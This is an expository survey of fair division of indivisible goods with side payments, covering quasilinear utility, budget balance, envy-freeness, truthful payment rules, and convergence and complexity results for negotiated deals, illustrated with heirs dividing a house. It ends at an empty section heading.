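# Dividing indivisible goods with side payments: deals, fair compensation and truthful payment rules

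## Agents, goods, allocations and payments: the basic definitions

Groups of people often have to decide who gets something they can't usefully divide, such as a house, a family business or a broadcasting licence. If they can pay one another, whoever takes the good can compensate the others. Economists and computer scientists study this problem under names such as fair division with money, partnership dissolution and resource allocation with side payments. Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) gives houses and heirlooms in estates and divorces as standard cases. It also includes silverware, which heirs could divide, but only at a cost that makes dividing it pointless. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) covers business partners who are splitting up, and also towns that need one shared hazardous-waste dump and must decide which town will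 host it and how much the others will owe.

Ana, Ben and Cara value a house at 90, 60 and 30, and only one of them can have it. Ana values it most, which is a reason to give it to her, but the valuations alone don't determine how much she should pay or what each of the others should get. That depends largely on who owns the house today. In case A, the three have inherited it jointly. In case B, Cara owns it and the other two would like to have it. They could also sell the house to a stranger and share the proceeds, but Cramton and colleagues set that option aside because transaction costs, or capital tied to the particular asset, can make an outside sale wasteful. An outside sale would also be wasteful if no stranger would pay anything near 90.

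### Goods and what they are worth

An agent is anyone who can hold goods and money: a person, a firm, a town, or a piece of software acting for one of these. There are $n$ agents and $m$ goods, both finite. Each good is indivisible, so no two agents can share it. An *allocation* assigns every good to exactly one agent. The goods an agent gets form her bundle, which may contain several goods or none. There are $n^m$ possible allocations, so there are only three for the house but 59,049 for three heirs dividing ten heirlooms.

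Thomson mostly works in a narrower setting where each agent takes at most one object, as housemates do with bedrooms. When there are fewer objects than people, he adds copies of a "null object", so if Ana took the house, Ben and Cara would each receive a null object.

A *deal* is a move from one allocation to a different one. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006), where the agents are programs that trade resources, defines a deal as a pair of allocations, one before and one after. Cara handing the house to Ana is a deal, and so is a three-way exchange of a dozen heirlooms.

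Agent $i$'s *valuation* $v_i$ gives a number for every bundle she might hold. For the house one number per person is enough, since an empty bundle is worth 0. With ten goods there are 1,024 bundles, and the value of a bundle need not follow from the values of its parts. Endriss and colleagues illustrate this with three agents and two resources:

| | First resource | Second resource | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
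| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Agent 1's valuation is *additive*, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, so $m$ numbers fully describe it. Agent 2's valuation has a *synergy*, because the pair is worth 11 more to her than the sum of the two goods' separate values. For agent 3, the pair is worth slightly less than the sum, as when a second car adds less value than the first. All three valuations are *monotone*, meaning that an extra good never lowers the value of a bundle. This assumption is reasonable for heirlooms but excludes burdens like the waste dump.

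*Total value*, which economists also call utilitarian social welfare, is the sum of the agents' values for the bundles they hold. An allocation is *efficient* if it has the highest possible total value. With additive valuations, giving each good to whoever values it most produces an efficient allocation. This method can fail when there are synergies between goods. In the table, agent 1 values the first resource most and agent 3 values the second most, so the method gives a total of 11. Giving both resources to agent 2 gives a total of 17, even though she is not the top valuer of either one.

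### Money, and which way the sign points

Agent $i$'s *transfer*, $t_i$, is the net money she receives. It is negative if she pays. If Ana takes the house and pays Ben and Cara 25 each, the transfers are −50 for Ana, +25 for Ben and +25 for Cara. They sum to zero because all the money comes from the group and stays in it.

The original papers use different signs for payments. Endriss and colleagues write $p(i)$ for the money an agent pays, so Ana's entry would be +50. *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2026) uses $p$ for money received, the usual choice in fair division, so her entry would be −50. Work on honest reporting uses both conventions. The lecture notes *The quasilinear Environment* (Narahari, 2012) count money received as positive, while the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* counts money paid as positive. A payment is money received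 if the formula for an agent's utility adds it to the value of the goods, and money paid if the formula subtracts it.

That formula, in the sign used here, is

$$u_i = v_i(A_i) + t_i,$$

where $A_i$ is agent $i$'s bundle. Ana, with the house and 50 less in the bank, has a utility of 90 − 50 = 40. Economists call utility of this form *quasilinear*, and nearly every result about side payments relies on it. It is a stronger assumption than it looks.

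Quasi-linear utility excludes wealth effects. Ana would swap the house for 90 whether she is rich or poor, and whether or not she has just paid her brother and sister. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, lists lack of liquidity, wealth effects and risk aversion as ways real people depart from this assumption.

Quasilinear utility also leaves out limits on cash. Ana may value the house at 90 but have only 10 in the bank. *Assignment Markets with Budget Constraints* (2022) calls quasilinear utility too strong an assumption for many markets, and *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) cites earlier work that names bidders' budget limits as one of the two main reasons radio spectrum auctions are complex. Cramton and colleagues assume that every partner starts with enough money to make any transfer the rule might require.

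When all agents are quasilinear, economists call utility *transferable* (*The Equilibrium Existence Duality*, 2020), meaning that a unit of money Ana pays to Ben lowers her utility by exactly as much as it raises his. This is doubtful between a rich sibling and a poor one, whose low figure for the house may reflect her means more than her wishes. But the assumption matters less than it may seem, because Ana and Cara can agree on a price for Cara's share without a common unit of well-being. They would need one to say that the house does Ana three times as much good as it does Cara. Similarly, Nehama points out that payments can make honest reporting worthwhile even if the designer charges each agent on a separate scale and cannot compare the scales.

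If utilities are quasilinear and the transfers sum to zero, the money cancels when we add up the utilities, so total utility equals total value. We can therefore decide who should hold the goods separately from who should pay whom. It is efficient for Ana to hold the house whether she pays 10 or 80 for it.

### Joint ownership and prior ownership

Thomson separates dividing what a group owns collectively, as in case A, from reallocating what its members already own individually, as in case B. Cramton and colleagues cover both by assuming that each agent $i$ starts with a share $r_i$ of the good, which she values at $r_i v_i$, and that the shares sum to one. Each heir has a third in case A, and Cara has everything in case B. The table compares what each person has if they refuse to take part with what they get if Ana takes the house and pays each of the others 25.

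| | Value of the house | Refusing, case A | Refusing, case B | Ana takes it and pays 25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Cara | 30 | 10 | 30 | 25 |

If the three are heirs, they all gain by agreeing, but if Cara owns the house, the same payments leave her 5 worse off, so she will refuse.

Even in case A, the meaning of "voluntary" depends on what it means to own a third of a house. Owning a third can mean having a one-in-three chance of winning the whole house in a lottery, which is how Cramton and colleagues interpret the licence lotteries of the US Federal Communications Commission. A weaker standard, which they attribute to earlier work by Samuelson, compares the outcome with being dispossessed, so Cara would have no complaint if she received nothing from the inheritance.

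The meaning of "fair" also changes when someone already owns the goods. Three heirs with equal claims can reasonably object if one of them does better than another. But suppose that Cara owns the house and sells it to Ana for 60. Ben has nothing and would rather have Cara's 60, but hardly anyone would say that the sale wrongs him. To remove his envy, the others would have to give him as much money as Cara gets, even though he never owned the house. Thomson cautions that, although people usually take ownership to mean that the owner must end up at least as well off as before, one can also treat the starting position as just information to consider when choosing the final allocation.

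### Five requirements

A *payment rule* takes the values that agents report and returns an allocation and transfers. One might want it to have five properties.

*Efficiency* means that the rule always picks an efficient allocation, so the house goes to Ana. Without payments, this would be harsh on Cara in case B, because she would lose the house and get nothing in return.

*Budget balance* means that the transfers sum to zero. *No deficit* is the weaker condition that they sum to zero or less. If Ana pays 60 and the others receive 20 each, there is no deficit, but 20 leaves the group. Narahari calls the two conditions strong and weak budget balance.

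*Individual rationality* means that no participant ends up worse off than if she had refused, so in case B Cara must get at least 30 for the house. Endriss and colleagues use a strict version for single deals, under which she must get more than 30, while an agent whose bundle does not change may break even. For agents who do not know one another's values, *Mechanism Design* distinguishes rules under which nobody ever loses (*ex post*) from rules under which nobody expects to lose, given what she knows about herself (*ex interim*). A rule that charges Ben a fee of 5 for taking part can meet the *ex interim* condition and still leave him 5 poorer when Ana outbids him.

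A rule is *envy-free* if no agent prefers another agent's goods and transfer to her own. Thomson traces this idea to Foley in 1967. Nobody envies anyone when Ana gets the house and pays Ben and Cara 25 each. Ana is left with a net gain of 40, which she prefers to their 25. In Ana's place, Ben would gain only 10, because the house is worth 60 to him and he would pay 50. Cara would lose 20 in Ana's place, so she also prefers her 25.

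*Truthfulness* is a property of the whole rule and cannot be judged from a single outcome. Suppose that the highest reporter takes the house and pays each of the others a third of her report. If Ana honestly reports 90, she pays 30 to each of the other two and is left with 30. If she knows that Ben will report 60, she can report 61, still get the house, and keep about 49. Under a *strategyproof* rule, reporting true values is best for each agent whatever the others report. The weaker standard of *Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires only that honesty is best on average, provided that the others are honest and each agent has correct beliefs about the probabilities of the others' values. Under this standard, Ana does not see Ben's report first and has to weigh what she saves by reporting low against the risk of losing the house.

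The five requirements conflict, and much of the theory is about which of them a group has to give up.

### Why the transfers should sum to zero

In an ordinary auction, bidders pay a seller, but heirs dividing goods among themselves have no seller to pay. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes money collected in such a setting as "burned", and Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, calls payments to a central authority an often unwanted cost.

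*Fair Allocation with Money* (Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi, 2025) has an example that can be used to measure the loss. Alice values an item at 20, George values it at 30, and George gets it. There are three ways to remove all envy. George can pay Alice between 10 and 15. He can instead give between 20 and 30 to charity, since Alice will not envy someone who has paid that much for the item. Or a sponsor can pay Alice between 20 and 30, and George pays nothing. The pair's total utility is 30 in the first arrangement and at most 10 in the second. If a sponsor is available, the third gives them a higher total than either of the others.

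Often there is no outside money available. *Fair Allocation with Optional Selling* (2026) gives the example of a divorcing couple who are dividing everything they have, so they have no other money to even out the division. Bredereck and colleagues raise the same objection to much of the work on subsidies.

Narahari proves more generally that, with quasilinear utilities and no outside funds, an outcome cannot be improved for one agent without hurting another if and only if the allocation is efficient and the transfers sum to zero. If money were left over, giving it to any agent would benefit that agent without hurting anyone else.

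### What a designer has to settle first

The first thing to define is ownership, which can be partial. Elmalem and colleagues allow unequal entitlements and judge fairness by utility per unit of share, so an heir with a double share expects double the utility. Ownership can also change over time. Applicants for a licence that the government will allocate by lottery are in the position of equal heirs before the draw and in case B the day after.

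Models also differ in who knows the agents' values. Siblings who know one another well may not need a truthful rule. Endriss and colleagues assume that a deal goes ahead whenever suitable payments exist, but warn that agents with private values may understate their interest to get better terms, causing the group to miss a good deal. Cramton and colleagues treat each partner's value as private but drawn from a probability distribution that everyone knows. They are uneasy about assuming the designer knows this distribution too, because the designer probably knows less about the partners than the partners do.

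The designer also has to find out how much money is available. A parent or a public body might pay a subsidy. Otherwise, the payments have to come from the agents' own cash. *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents* (Pommey) starts from the observation that whoever values the asset most must also be able to afford the others' shares.

Finally, the cases differ in whether the agents may refuse. In case A, a will or a court can bind Ana, Ben and Cara to a procedure, and then only its fairness protects them. In case B, Cara can refuse and stay in her house.

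## When money makes a deal acceptable

In case B, Cara owns the house and values it at 30, while Ana values it at 90. If nobody can pay Cara, she won't give it up, because the other two possible allocations leave her with nothing. Total value therefore stays at 30 when it could be 90. In lecture slides from 2004, Endriss and colleagues compare a transfer without payment to asking someone for their car because you value it more than they do.

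With money, Ana can offer Cara 50 for her house. The house is worth 30 to Cara and 90 to Ana, so Cara gains 20 and Ana gains 40. Whether payments can make a deal acceptable to everyone in this way depends only on how the deal changes total value.

### The test for a deal

Suppose a deal moves the group from allocation $A$ to allocation $A'$. Let $V(A)$ be the total value of $A$, and let $g_i = v_i(A'_i) - v_i(A_i)$ be the change in the value of agent $i$'s goods, which is negative for someone who gives up a good she likes. The deal is individually rational, in the strict sense used for negotiation, if some set of transfers that sum to zero gives

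$$g_i + t_i > 0$$

for every agent, except that an agent whose bundle stays the same may have a transfer of exactly zero. Endriss and colleagues prove that such transfers exist if and only if $V(A') > V(A)$.

To prove the "only if" part, suppose that suitable transfers exist. Then $g_i + t_i$ is positive for every agent whose bundle changes and at least zero for everyone else. Every deal changes at least one bundle, so the sum of $g_i + t_i$ over all agents is positive. The transfers add up to zero, so this sum equals $V(A') - V(A)$, and total value must have risen.

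For the "if" part, suppose that total value rises by $G = V(A') - V(A)$, and give each of the $n$ agents the transfer

$$t_i = -g_i + \frac{G}{n}.$$

The first term cancels whatever the agent gains or loses on the goods, and the second gives her an equal share of the total gain. The transfers sum to $-G + G = 0$, and everyone ends up better off by $G/n$. When Cara sells the house to Ana, total value rises by 60, so each agent gains 20:

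| | Change in value of goods | Transfer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +90 | −70 | 20 |
| Ben | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| Cara | −30 | +50 | 20 |

Ben receives 20 even though he takes no part in the sale. Paying him keeps the formula simple but isn't required, because the definition allows an uninvolved agent a transfer of zero. The proof also works if only the agents whose bundles change share the gain. Ana and Cara would then gain 30 each, at a price of 60. If Ben is left out, any price above 30 and below 90 makes the sale acceptable, and Endriss and colleagues leave open how Ana and Cara would agree on one.

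Payments can't make a deal acceptable to everyone if it lowers total value. If Ana already owned the house, she would want more than 90 for it and Ben would pay less than 60, so no price would suit them both.

The people making a deal can apply this test without knowing anything about the rest of the group. Each agent cares only about her own bundle, so the sale of the house between Ana and Cara does not affect the value of what Ben holds. Their combined gain of 60 is therefore also the group's gain.

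### Why negotiation does not get stuck

Endriss and colleagues show that agents who keep making individually rational deals until none is left will always end at an efficient allocation. They credit the original theorem to Sandholm, who proved it in 1998 for agents that pass tasks among themselves to reduce the total cost of the work.

Every deal raises total value, so the agents can never return to an allocation they have left. There are only finitely many allocations, so the negotiation must stop. It can stop only at an efficient allocation. If an allocation $A$ is not efficient, some other allocation $A'$ has a higher total value, so the deal from $A$ to $A'$ is individually rational and the agents still have a deal to make.

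In case B, Cara might sell the house directly to Ana for 60, or she might sell it to Ben for 45 and Ben might then sell it to Ana for 75. Ana ends up with the house either way, but the direct sale gives Ana and Cara a gain of 30 each and Ben nothing, while the longer route gives Ben 30 and the other two 15 each. The order of the deals affects how much each person gains, but not the total value at the end.

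Endriss and colleagues concede that the theorem can look almost trivial. A deal may move any number of goods among any number of agents, so a single deal could take the group to an efficient allocation. The theorem is useful because it holds for any sequence of deals. A poorly chosen early deal never prevents the group from reaching an efficient allocation, and a group that runs out of time still has a higher total value than it started with. The slides also put the maximum number of deals at one fewer than the number of allocations, so three heirs dividing ten heirlooms could make at most 59,048 deals.

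### What the theorem assumes

The agents must be able to find and propose any deal that would raise total value. This is easy when they are dividing one house, but hard when they are dividing ten heirlooms. If the rules let them trade only one good at a time, they can get stuck at an inefficient allocation, because some improvements require trading several goods at once.

The agents must also be *myopic*, meaning that they judge each deal only against what they have now. A myopic Cara accepts 45 from Ben. If she looked ahead, she might refuse, because she knows Ana would pay more. Looking ahead can help Cara, but it can also block a sale. If she insists on 85 and Ana insists on 35, Cara keeps the house.

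The theorem also requires the agents to know one another's values or state them honestly. Suppose Cara claims the house is worth 70 to her, and Ana claims it is worth only 65 to her. If these claims were true, selling the house to Ana would lower total value by 5, so they may abandon a deal that would actually have raised it by 60.

Finally, the agents need enough cash. Ana, for example, may have to pay almost 90. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003) add in *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* that if agents could value a bundle at infinity, as someone who calls an heirloom priceless might, the theorem would hold only if they had unlimited funds.

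### Negotiating without money

The 2003 paper gives two reasons to study negotiation without payments. Agents may be short of cash, or they may know which bundles they prefer but be unable to put a price on each one. Barter only requires them to rank the bundles.

Without money, Endriss and colleagues relax the condition for accepting a deal. Under *cooperative rationality*, nobody may lose and at least one agent must gain. Requiring everyone involved to gain would rule out gifts. If Ben holds a piano that is worth nothing to him, he gains nothing by giving it away. A token payment would persuade him, but without money he has to be willing to give it away for free.

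Any sequence of cooperatively rational deals ends at a *Pareto optimal* allocation, where no other allocation is better for one agent without being worse for another. The proof is much like the one for deals with payments. Each deal raises total value, so the negotiation must end, and if the final allocation were not Pareto optimal, the agents would still have an acceptable deal to make.

This is a much weaker guarantee. All three allocations of the house are Pareto optimal, because taking it from its owner would make the owner worse off. Cara can therefore keep the house, at a total value of 30, without violating the theorem.

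Barter can still raise total value when there are several goods. In the earlier example with two resources, agent 1 values them at 5 and 3, and agent 3 values them at 2 and 6. Suppose that agent 1 starts with the second resource and agent 3 with the first. If they swap, both gain, and total value rises from 5 to 11. Agent 2 values the pair at 17 but owns neither resource, so without money she has nothing to offer for them. With money, she can buy them by paying 7 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 3, which leaves each of the three better off by 2 than after the swap.

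In the special case where valuations are additive and each good is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, agents who are willing to give away what they don't need will reach an efficient allocation without payments. An agent who holds a good that is worth 0 to her and 1 to someone else can hand it over at no loss.

### Whether total value favours the rich

Total value measures what people would pay, and the rich can pay more. Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), describes a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park and residents of a poor neighbourhood only $500,000, although a park would improve the well-being of both groups equally. A city that maximises willingness to pay would build a park only in the rich neighbourhood.

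*Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) treats a person's willingness to pay for an object as the good the object does her divided by the good a unit of money does her. Suppose that living in the house would give Ana and Cara 90 units of well-being each. Cara is poor, so a unit of money gives her 3 units of well-being, while it gives Ana only 1. Ana then values the house at 90 and Cara values it at 30. Taking the house from Cara and giving it to Ana would raise total value by 60 without adding to their combined well-being.

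Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, the usual standard in the economic analysis of law, requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. As Choi explains in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (2023), this compensation is hypothetical. Choi also argues that it makes little sense to call a policy biased towards the rich if the rich themselves pay for it. Liscow accepts efficient policies if the poor receive compensation for their smaller share. In the theorem's deals, the buyer actually pays the seller. If Ana buys the house at a price of $p$, her well-being rises by $90 - p$ and Cara's by $3p - 90$, so both gain at any price between 30 and 90.

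This reply is a good defence of the sale, but it doesn't justify any particular price. At a price of 35, Ana gains 55 units of well-being and Cara gains 15. At 85, Ana gains 5 and Cara gains 165. Cara would accept either price, and she might accept the low one because she is poor. Dworczak and colleagues observe that poverty tends to make sellers accept lower prices. Compensation also doesn't settle who should have owned the house in the first place. If Ben is poor too, he may need the house more than anyone and still be unable to outbid Ana.

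If everyone knows the values, the group can set a high price to help Cara, and Ana will still get the house. This is harder when values are private. Dworczak and colleagues consider a market with equally many buyers and sellers, whose values for the good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the same amount of money benefits sellers three times as much as buyers, the market-clearing price is 1/4, and three quarters of the goods change hands. To maximise total well-being, a planner would instead charge buyers 1/2, pay those who sell 1/6, and divide the difference among all the sellers, including those who keep their goods. The sellers would receive more money overall, but only half of the goods would change hands, so some worthwhile trades would be lost.

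Another reply is to leave redistribution to taxes. Choi credits Kaplow and Shavell with the argument that legal rules should aim only at efficiency, because taxes and transfers are a better way to help the poor. Liscow answers that governments may never make those transfers, though he considers this an open empirical question. The dispute matters most for public decisions such as the parks, where the losers may get nothing. Ana and Cara, by contrast, can adjust the price between themselves without waiting for tax changes.

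A group could also give more weight to the gains of its poorer members. In the model of Dworczak and colleagues, maximising total willingness to pay means giving everyone's monetary gains equal weight, though other weights are possible. It is hard to know whom to favour. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) models a planner who can see what buyers would pay but not how much this depends on their income and how much on their taste. The paper shows that favouring those who would pay less makes sense if they also tend to be poorer, but can backfire if they are just less interested in the good.

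The objection mostly does not apply to goods that people want only for profit. Liscow points out that a dollar of profit is worth a dollar to rich and poor owners alike. If heirs want a family firm only for its profits and expect to earn different amounts from it, their valuations reflect those expected earnings, not their wealth. The objection is much stronger for a house they want to live in.

### When utility is not quasilinear

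Dworczak and colleagues point out that utility can be quasilinear even if a unit of money benefits some people more than others. The objection about wealth therefore doesn't invalidate the test for a deal. But the test works only if each person trades off goods against money at a constant rate.

Suppose Dora owns a house and has 40 in the bank, while Emil has 60 and no house. For each of them, owning the house is as good as doubling their money. Dora would sell only for more than 40, since she would need more than 80 in the bank to be better off without the house. Emil would pay only less than 30, since he would need more than 30 left over for the house and the remaining money to be better than having 60. No price suits both, so Dora keeps the house. If Emil had owned the house and their bank balances were the same, he would have wanted more than 60 for it and Dora would have paid less than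 20, so he would have kept it.

Dora and Emil each have one price for buying the house and a higher one for selling it, so neither has a single value to add up. Choi notes that psychology can create a similar gap, because people may demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Wealth alone can also determine who gets the house. If Emil had 100, he would pay almost 50, and Dora would sell to him even though their tastes are identical.

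Economists know this problem from the *Coase theorem*, the claim that people who can bargain freely will put a resource to the same use no matter who owns it at first. *Detrimental externalities, pollution rights, and the 'Coase theorem'* considers two agents who trade rights to pollute. If their preferences are quasilinear, the final amount of pollution does not depend on who starts with the rights. Hurwicz argued in 1995 that quasilinear preferences are also necessary for this result, a conclusion that the paper questions. Medema (2016) recounts how later commentators came to state the theorem with the words "income effects aside", a qualification that excludes the same wealth effects as quasilinear utility does.

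Part of the convergence result still holds without quasilinear utility, as long as everyone prefers more money to less. Suppose a series of acceptable deals brought the group back to an earlier allocation of goods. Nobody would be worse off and somebody would be better off. Since everyone would have the same goods as before, somebody would have more money and nobody would have less, which is impossible if the total amount of money is fixed. The negotiation must therefore still end, at a point where no further deal would benefit everyone involved. But the final allocation can now depend on who owned the goods at the start and what people paid along the way.

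Dworczak and colleagues defend the constant rate as an approximation for trades too small to change anyone's wealth much. The approximation is reasonable for a set of spoons, but much less so for a house that makes up most of a family's wealth.

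## Which deals are needed, and how hard they are to find

Some improvements require trading several goods at once, and this can happen with just two goods. Endriss and colleagues give an example with two agents, whose goods could be a camera and a lens:

| | Camera | Lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Agent 1 owns both the camera and the lens, which together are worth 7 to her and 8 to agent 2. If she sells only the camera, she keeps a lens worth 3 to her and so loses 4, but agent 2 would pay less than 3 for the camera. If she sells only the lens, she loses 5, and agent 2 would again pay less than 3. But if she sells the pair for 7.5, both agents gain 0.5.

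Agents who trade one good at a time would therefore get stuck here. Their allocation is a *local optimum*, meaning that no deal they can make would raise total value, although a better allocation exists.

### Types of deal

Sandholm, who proved the original convergence theorem, sorted deals by how many goods and agents they involve. Any of them can include payments.

| Type | What changes hands | Example |
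|---|---|---|
| Single-good | One good | Ana sells Ben a piano |
| Cluster | Several goods, from one agent to another | Ana sells Ben a piano and its stool |
| Swap | One good each way between two agents | Ana gives Ben a piano for his clock |
| Multi-agent | At most one good from each agent to each of the others | Ana's piano goes to Ben, his clock to Cara and her desk to Ana |
| Combined | Any number of goods among any number of agents | The same exchange, but Ana's piano stool also goes to Ben |

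A *bilateral* deal involves exactly two agents and any number of goods. All single-good deals, cluster deals and swaps are bilateral.

Sometimes even bilateral deals are not enough. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2009), in *Simple negotiation schemes for agents with simple preferences*, describe three agents who each have a use for only one good at a time, so that any larger bundle is worth 0 to them:

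| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Agent 1 starts with good 2, agent 2 with good 3 and agent 3 with good 1, for a total value of 12. The total would be 15 if everyone had her favourite, and no other allocation is worth more than 9. If agents 1 and 2 swapped, for instance, agent 2 would gain 1 but agent 1 would lose 4. The three agents can only raise the total by passing on all three goods in a single deal.

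### Why almost any deal can be indispensable

Endriss and colleagues prove that almost any deal can be necessary. If a deal does not split into two smaller deals between separate groups of agents, there are valuations and a starting allocation from which the agents can reach an efficient allocation only by making exactly that deal.

To prove this, suppose the deal leads from allocation $A$ to allocation $A'$, and choose an agent $j$ whose bundle it changes. Let every agent value her bundle in $A'$ at 1. Let every agent except $j$ also value her bundle in $A$ at 1, and let all other bundles be worth 0. With $n$ agents, $A'$ has total value $n$ and $A$ has total value $n-1$.

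In any other allocation, at least one agent holds a bundle that she has in neither $A$ nor $A'$. Otherwise some of the agents could complete their part of the deal without the rest, and the deal would split. So no other allocation is worth more than $n-1$. Starting from $A$, only the deal to $A'$ raises total value, so it is the only one the agents would accept.

These valuations are all-or-nothing, which is about as simple as preferences can be. The theorem also holds for monotone valuations, where adding a good never lowers a bundle's value. To prove this, let each bundle be worth the number of goods in it, plus a small bonus if it was worth 1 before. The total number of goods is the same in every allocation, so allocations differ in total value only through the bonuses, and the earlier argument still works.

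The condition about splitting is necessary. Suppose a deal moves one good from agent 1 to agent 2 and another from agent 3 to agent 4. If the whole deal raises total value, at least one half does too, and the two agents involved can carry out that half by themselves. Sandholm's original theorem left out this condition, and Endriss and colleagues corrected the theorem.

Any negotiation procedure that limits the number of goods or agents in a deal will therefore fail for some valuations. But the proof chooses the valuations to fit a single deal, so the theorem doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice.

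### When it is enough to trade one good at a time

If all valuations are additive, single-good deals are enough to reach an efficient allocation. Total value is then the sum of what each good is worth to its holder. If another allocation has a higher total, at least one good must be worth more to the agent who holds it in that allocation than to its current owner. Selling just that good to that agent raises total value, so the two can agree on a price. So the agents run out of acceptable single-good deals only when the allocation is efficient.

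This result also extends to goods that come in sets. For example, a family might agree that the pieces of a dinner service affect one another's value but not the value of the clocks. Suppose that all agents divide the goods into the same blocks of at most $k$ goods, and that goods affect one another's value only within a block. Endriss and colleagues report that deals of at most $k$ goods are then enough. The proof is the same, with blocks in place of goods. Because everyone has to use the same blocks, if Ana thinks the clock belongs with the desk and Ben thinks it belongs with the piano, all three goods form a single block.

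A valuation is *modular* if it is additive except that the empty bundle may also have a value. This value is added to that of every bundle, so it makes no difference to negotiation. Chevaleyre and colleagues show that the modular class is *maximal*, meaning that if agents may have any modular valuation, allowing even one other valuation breaks the guarantee for single-good deals. With three or more agents, it also breaks the guarantee for bilateral deals.

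They prove this by constructing a case in which one agent has a non-modular valuation and negotiation stops before reaching the highest total value. The construction depends on whether two goods are worth more or less together than separately. For example, suppose that Ana values a camera at 30, a lens at 30 and the pair at 90. Ben owns the camera, Cara owns the lens, and each of them values either item at 40 and the pair at 80. Total value is 80, and it would be 90 if Ana had both items. But she would pay less than 30 for the camera alone, and Ben wants more than 40 for it. The same is true of Cara and the lens. If all three negotiate together, Ana can pay Ben and Cara 43 each and still gain 4.

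Now suppose that Ana needs only one car, so having the red car, the blue car or both is worth 60 to her. She owns the blue car, which Cara values at 30. Ben owns the red one, which he values at 20. Ben has no use for the blue car and Cara has none for the red. Total value is 80, and it would rise to 90 if Ana bought the red car and sold the blue one to Cara. But if Ana sold first, she would lose 60 and Cara would gain only 30. If she bought first, she would gain nothing and Ben would lose 20. All three have to commit at once, as people do in a chain of house sales.

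Despite maximality, single-good deals can still be enough when valuations are not modular. Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of two agents who each value either of two goods at 10 but the pair at 0. If one agent has both goods, passing one to the other agent raises their total value from 0 to 20.

They also show that no condition on individual valuations can identify exactly the cases where single-good deals are enough. Suppose one kind of agent values two goods at 1 and 2 and the pair at 3, while another kind values either good at 5 and the pair also at 5. Two agents of the same kind can always reach the highest total value through single-good deals. But if there is one agent of each kind, and the first holds the good she values at 1 while the second holds the other, the only improvement is a swap, which raises total value from 6 to 7.

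### How many deals it can take

With additive valuations, negotiation by single-good deals is short. Every acceptable deal passes a good to someone who values it more than its current holder, so a good never returns to an agent who has sold it. With $n$ agents, each good can change hands at most $n-1$ times, and $m$ goods therefore need at most

$$m(n-1)$$

deals. Three heirs with ten heirlooms would need at most 20, or at most 10 if every heirloom went straight to the person who values it most, compared with a maximum of 59,048 for deals of any size.

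With other valuations, single-good deals can take extremely long even when they do lead to an efficient allocation. Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, proves that two agents with $m \geq 7$ goods may need at least

$$\frac{77}{256}\,2^m - 2$$

deals, which is 306 for ten goods. This is the length of the shortest acceptable route, so better planning would not help.

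Dunne's construction uses a path through the possible allocations on which any two allocations that aren't neighbours assign at least two goods differently. A single-good deal therefore leads either to a neighbour on the path or off the path, so the agents can't take a shortcut. Dunne then sets the total value to 1 at the first allocation on the path, 2 at the next, and so on, and to 0 everywhere off the path, so the only acceptable single-good deal at each point is the next step along the path.

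In an example with four goods, agent 1 starts with nothing and ends with goods 1, 2 and 4. Three transfers would be enough if the agents could ignore losses along the way, but the acceptable route takes seven. Agent 1 receives good 1, then good 3, then good 2, gives back good 1, receives good 4, gives back good 3 and receives good 1 again.

Dunne concedes that such valuations are highly artificial. With monotone valuations, the bound for an even number of goods, from 14 upwards, falls to $\frac{77}{128}\,2^{m/2} - 3$. It still grows exponentially, from 74 deals for 14 goods to 613 for 20. Limiting the number of agents in a deal can also mean that many more deals are needed. Dunne constructs cases in which $k$ agents can do in one deal what would take exponentially many acceptable deals of at most $k-1$ agents, and could not be done at all through acceptable deals of at most $k-2$ agents.

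The number of deals is only part of the work of negotiating, since agents also have to exchange proposals before they agree on each deal. *On the Communication Complexity of Multilateral Trading* (2005) studies this work as a whole.

### How hard it is to find the right deal

Finding an efficient allocation is *NP-hard* in general, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. Suppose that each heir wants one particular set of heirlooms and has no use for anything less. The family then has to find the most valuable collection of sets that do not overlap, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

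Predicting whether simple deals will work can also be hard. Dunne reports that it is NP-hard to decide whether acceptable single-good deals can lead from one given allocation to a better one, even for two agents with monotone valuations. The general problem is as hard as the planning problems of classical artificial intelligence, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

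A system designer might instead want to know whether single-good deals will always reach an efficient allocation, whatever the starting point. Chevaleyre and colleagues show that deciding this is also NP-hard for many compact ways of describing valuations, even with only two agents. Their result does not cover valuations listed in full, bundle by bundle, but such a list quickly becomes too long to write as the number of goods grows.

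The agents also have to communicate their values, an obstacle that faster computers would not remove. With unrestricted valuations, any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods in the worst case. This is true of both negotiation and central planning, even if each extra good is worth less to an agent the more she already has.

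### What happens when agents mix deal types

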